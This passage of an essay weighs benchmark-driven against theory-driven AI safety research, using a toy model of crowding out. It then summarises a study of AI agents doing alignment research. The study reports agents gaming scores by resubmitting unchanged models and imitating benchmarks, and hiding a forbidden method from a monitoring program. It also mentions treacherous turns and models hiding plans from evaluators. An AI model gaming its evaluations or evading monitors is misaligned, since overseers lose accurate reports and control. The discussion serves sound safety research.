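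The safetywashing study provides some evidence of this narrowing. Ren and colleagues define AI safety, for machine learning research, as clearly delineated goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Showing that a goal is separable requires measurement. They left transparency, anomaly detection and trojans out of their study because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. They did not suggest dropping those areas, but their definition gives no way to classify a problem that nobody can yet score.

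Both sides complain that some work is wrongly treated as safety research. Soares describes newcomers who end up doing capabilities work with a veneer of alignment research, and Ren and colleagues describe papers that count as safety because of who wrote them. To judge a paper, Soares would ask which part of the alignment problem it addresses, while Ren and colleagues would ask how strongly its benchmark correlates with capabilities.

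### The record of theory without scores

Ren and colleagues call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research. They object to long chains of verbal reasoning about how deep learning will behave, such as arguments that systems will become resistant to attack without dedicated work. But they accept that speculation can help people spot possible failures, and give the example of corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it.

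*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay critical of the field, makes a broader case against theory. It credits Christiano with useful concepts but doubts his later attempt to make progress through mathematical arguments, on the grounds that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment and intuition. Even Soares expected the theorists he favours to need about a century, at the pace of the previous decade, to produce an adequate understanding of minds.

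Theorists have been better at identifying possible hazards than at solving them. For example, the idea of the treacherous turn came from theory, and researchers later built staged scenarios around parts of it. Ren and colleagues also rely on forecasts when they advise researchers to choose problems that will remain as models grow, since this requires a judgement about systems that nobody has built. Correlations across existing models can inform that judgement but can't settle it.

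Experiment worked in deep learning because engineers could see when a network failed, so its success there doesn't show that it will work on failures that stay hidden from the people running the experiments.

### Whether scored work leads to harder work

Hendrycks and Woodside hoped that benchmarks would train people as well as produce scores. If some of those people later take up harder problems, the benchmark will have helped the neglected work. There is little evidence on whether this happens, since most of the safety authors Roytburg and Miller counted had only one paper in the data.

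One well-documented case runs in the opposite direction, from theory to a benchmark. Stuart Armstrong worked on alignment theory for many years before he and his colleagues published the benchmark, which he defended in an exchange that Soares reproduces. It uses images of faces with words written on them. In the labelled images the expression and the word always agree, so a classifier could learn either one, which is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun. The unlabelled images include some that disagree, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". A good algorithm should notice that two features could explain its labels and ask a person which was meant.

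Assessing his own project, Armstrong said that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, at least for a time, and that practical experiments were already producing theoretical insights. Soares replied that asking about ambiguous cases was a simple tool worth having, but didn't help direct a very capable system towards any chosen goal in the first place.

### What the dispute turns on

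A small model shows how these claims fit together. Let the value of a group's work be

$$\text{researchers} \times \text{carry-over rate} \times \text{importance}$$

The carry-over rate is the share of the work that ends up reducing the real hazard. For unscored work it mostly reflects the chance of getting anywhere at all. Suppose a benchmark brings $N$ researchers to a scored problem, and $D$ of them would otherwise have worked on an unscored one. The change in value is

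$$\Delta V = N c_s I_s - D c_u I_u$$

where $c$ is the carry-over rate, $I$ the importance, and the subscripts mark scored and unscored work. The benchmark does net harm if the diverted share $D/N$ exceeds $c_s I_s / (c_u I_u)$.

In the table, $N$ is 1,000, and importance is 10 for the unscored problem and 5 for the scored one. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumptions | Diverted | Carry-over, scored | Carry-over, unscored | Gain | Loss | Net |
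|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to favour benchmarks | 20 | 20% | 5% | 1,000 | 10 | +990 |
| Chosen to favour the critics | 100 | 1% | 10% | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Critics' numbers, fewer diverted | 20 | 1% | 10% | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| Critics' numbers, weaker theory | 100 | 1% | 5% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Critics' numbers, scored work carries over better | 100 | 20% | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | +900 |

These quantities multiply, so the answer depends most on the one people disagree about by the largest factor. They might disagree about importance by a factor of a few, and someone could in principle count the diverted researchers. But estimates of how much scored work carries over range from a large share to nothing. Soares would put it close to nothing for most current work, and if nothing carries over, a thousand recruits help no more than ten.

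The critics' claim of crowding out requires both a low carry-over rate and some diversion of people, money or attention from the harder, unscored problem. If nobody leaves that problem, a useless benchmark wastes the time of people who would have been doing other machine learning, but the harder problem is no worse off.

How much of a benchmark gain reflects a real safety improvement varies between benchmarks. Human raters confirmed much of the gain in detoxification. But resistance to small image changes transferred poorly to other attacks, and models that had "unlearned" dangerous facts recovered most of them after retraining. A funder can therefore estimate this share separately for each benchmark, at least where the hazard already exists and someone can check.

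The calculation should also count recruits who gain training and later move to the unscored problem. If 5% of the 1,000 recruits move and do as well there as the people the unscored problem lost, they contribute $50 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 50$, which brings the critics' total from −50 to zero. This assumes they move early enough to matter.

Soares would count separate lines of attack as well as people. He wrote that about a hundred largely independent research programmes would make him think the odds might be favourable. If each had a 1% chance of success, a hundred programmes would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, while five would give 5%. By this measure, another hundred people working on one popular benchmark would add little.

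### Automated researchers and their need for scores

AI agents now do some safety research, and they depend on scores more than people do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, describes how agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, power-seeking and hallucination.

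Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring program checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score, and posted the result where the other four could build on it. This went on for up to 48 hours. Agents never saw the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model.

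Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed, and then took the geometric mean:

$$S = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{k} \frac{s_b - s_b^{0}}{1 - s_b^{0}}\right)^{1/k}$$

Here $s_b^{0}$ is the untrained model's score on benchmark $b$ and $s_b$ is the trained model's. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 40%, but it scores zero on this measure, so an agent can't succeed by fitting one test. The evaluators also threw out any method that significantly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

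The scores rose for all ten failures. In each case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The best methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This suggests that several different tests of a failure can guide real improvement where one would mislead, which is useful evidence on the carry-over rate.

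Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years' experience on average, to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

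In a further test, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The agent took about 60 hours and used around 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The audit covered only the same ten failures, and the agent had been optimising for that score.

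The failures are defined more narrowly than the hazards they are named after. "Deception" here means stating something the model knows is false when under pressure, and "power seeking" means taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage the model does not need. Both can be scored in a small model, but neither definition covers a capable system that hides a plan from its evaluators.

The agents also clustered around similar methods, much as people do. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on earlier published work. For power-seeking, 95% used one family of training techniques. Chen and colleagues pushed agents towards more novel methods by adding a judge that rejected familiar ones. The novel method did much better than the usual one in the power-seeking audit but worse in the sycophancy audit.

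Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, they built training data that imitated the benchmark or hid a forbidden method from the reviewing program. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

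An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. This cheap labour could reverse the crowding out if experienced people leave scored problems to agents and work on unscored ones, or worsen it if companies respond by buying more work on scored problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and then refine the most promising ones. The scarce skill would then be turning a vague hazard into a set of valid tests, which is what the 2021 proposal asked researchers to do.

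The agents have nothing to optimise when a problem has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues say this is true of failures that are new, rare or too minor in today's models for anyone to have written a test. They also expect harder failures to appear only during tasks that last for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

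One proposal is to train a model to forecast the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. Another is to build a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Both would shorten the time between noticing a problem and scoring it. But the forecaster would learn from failures that people had already recognised, and the tool needs at least a few recorded cases, so neither could use misbehaviour that a system has so far hidden.
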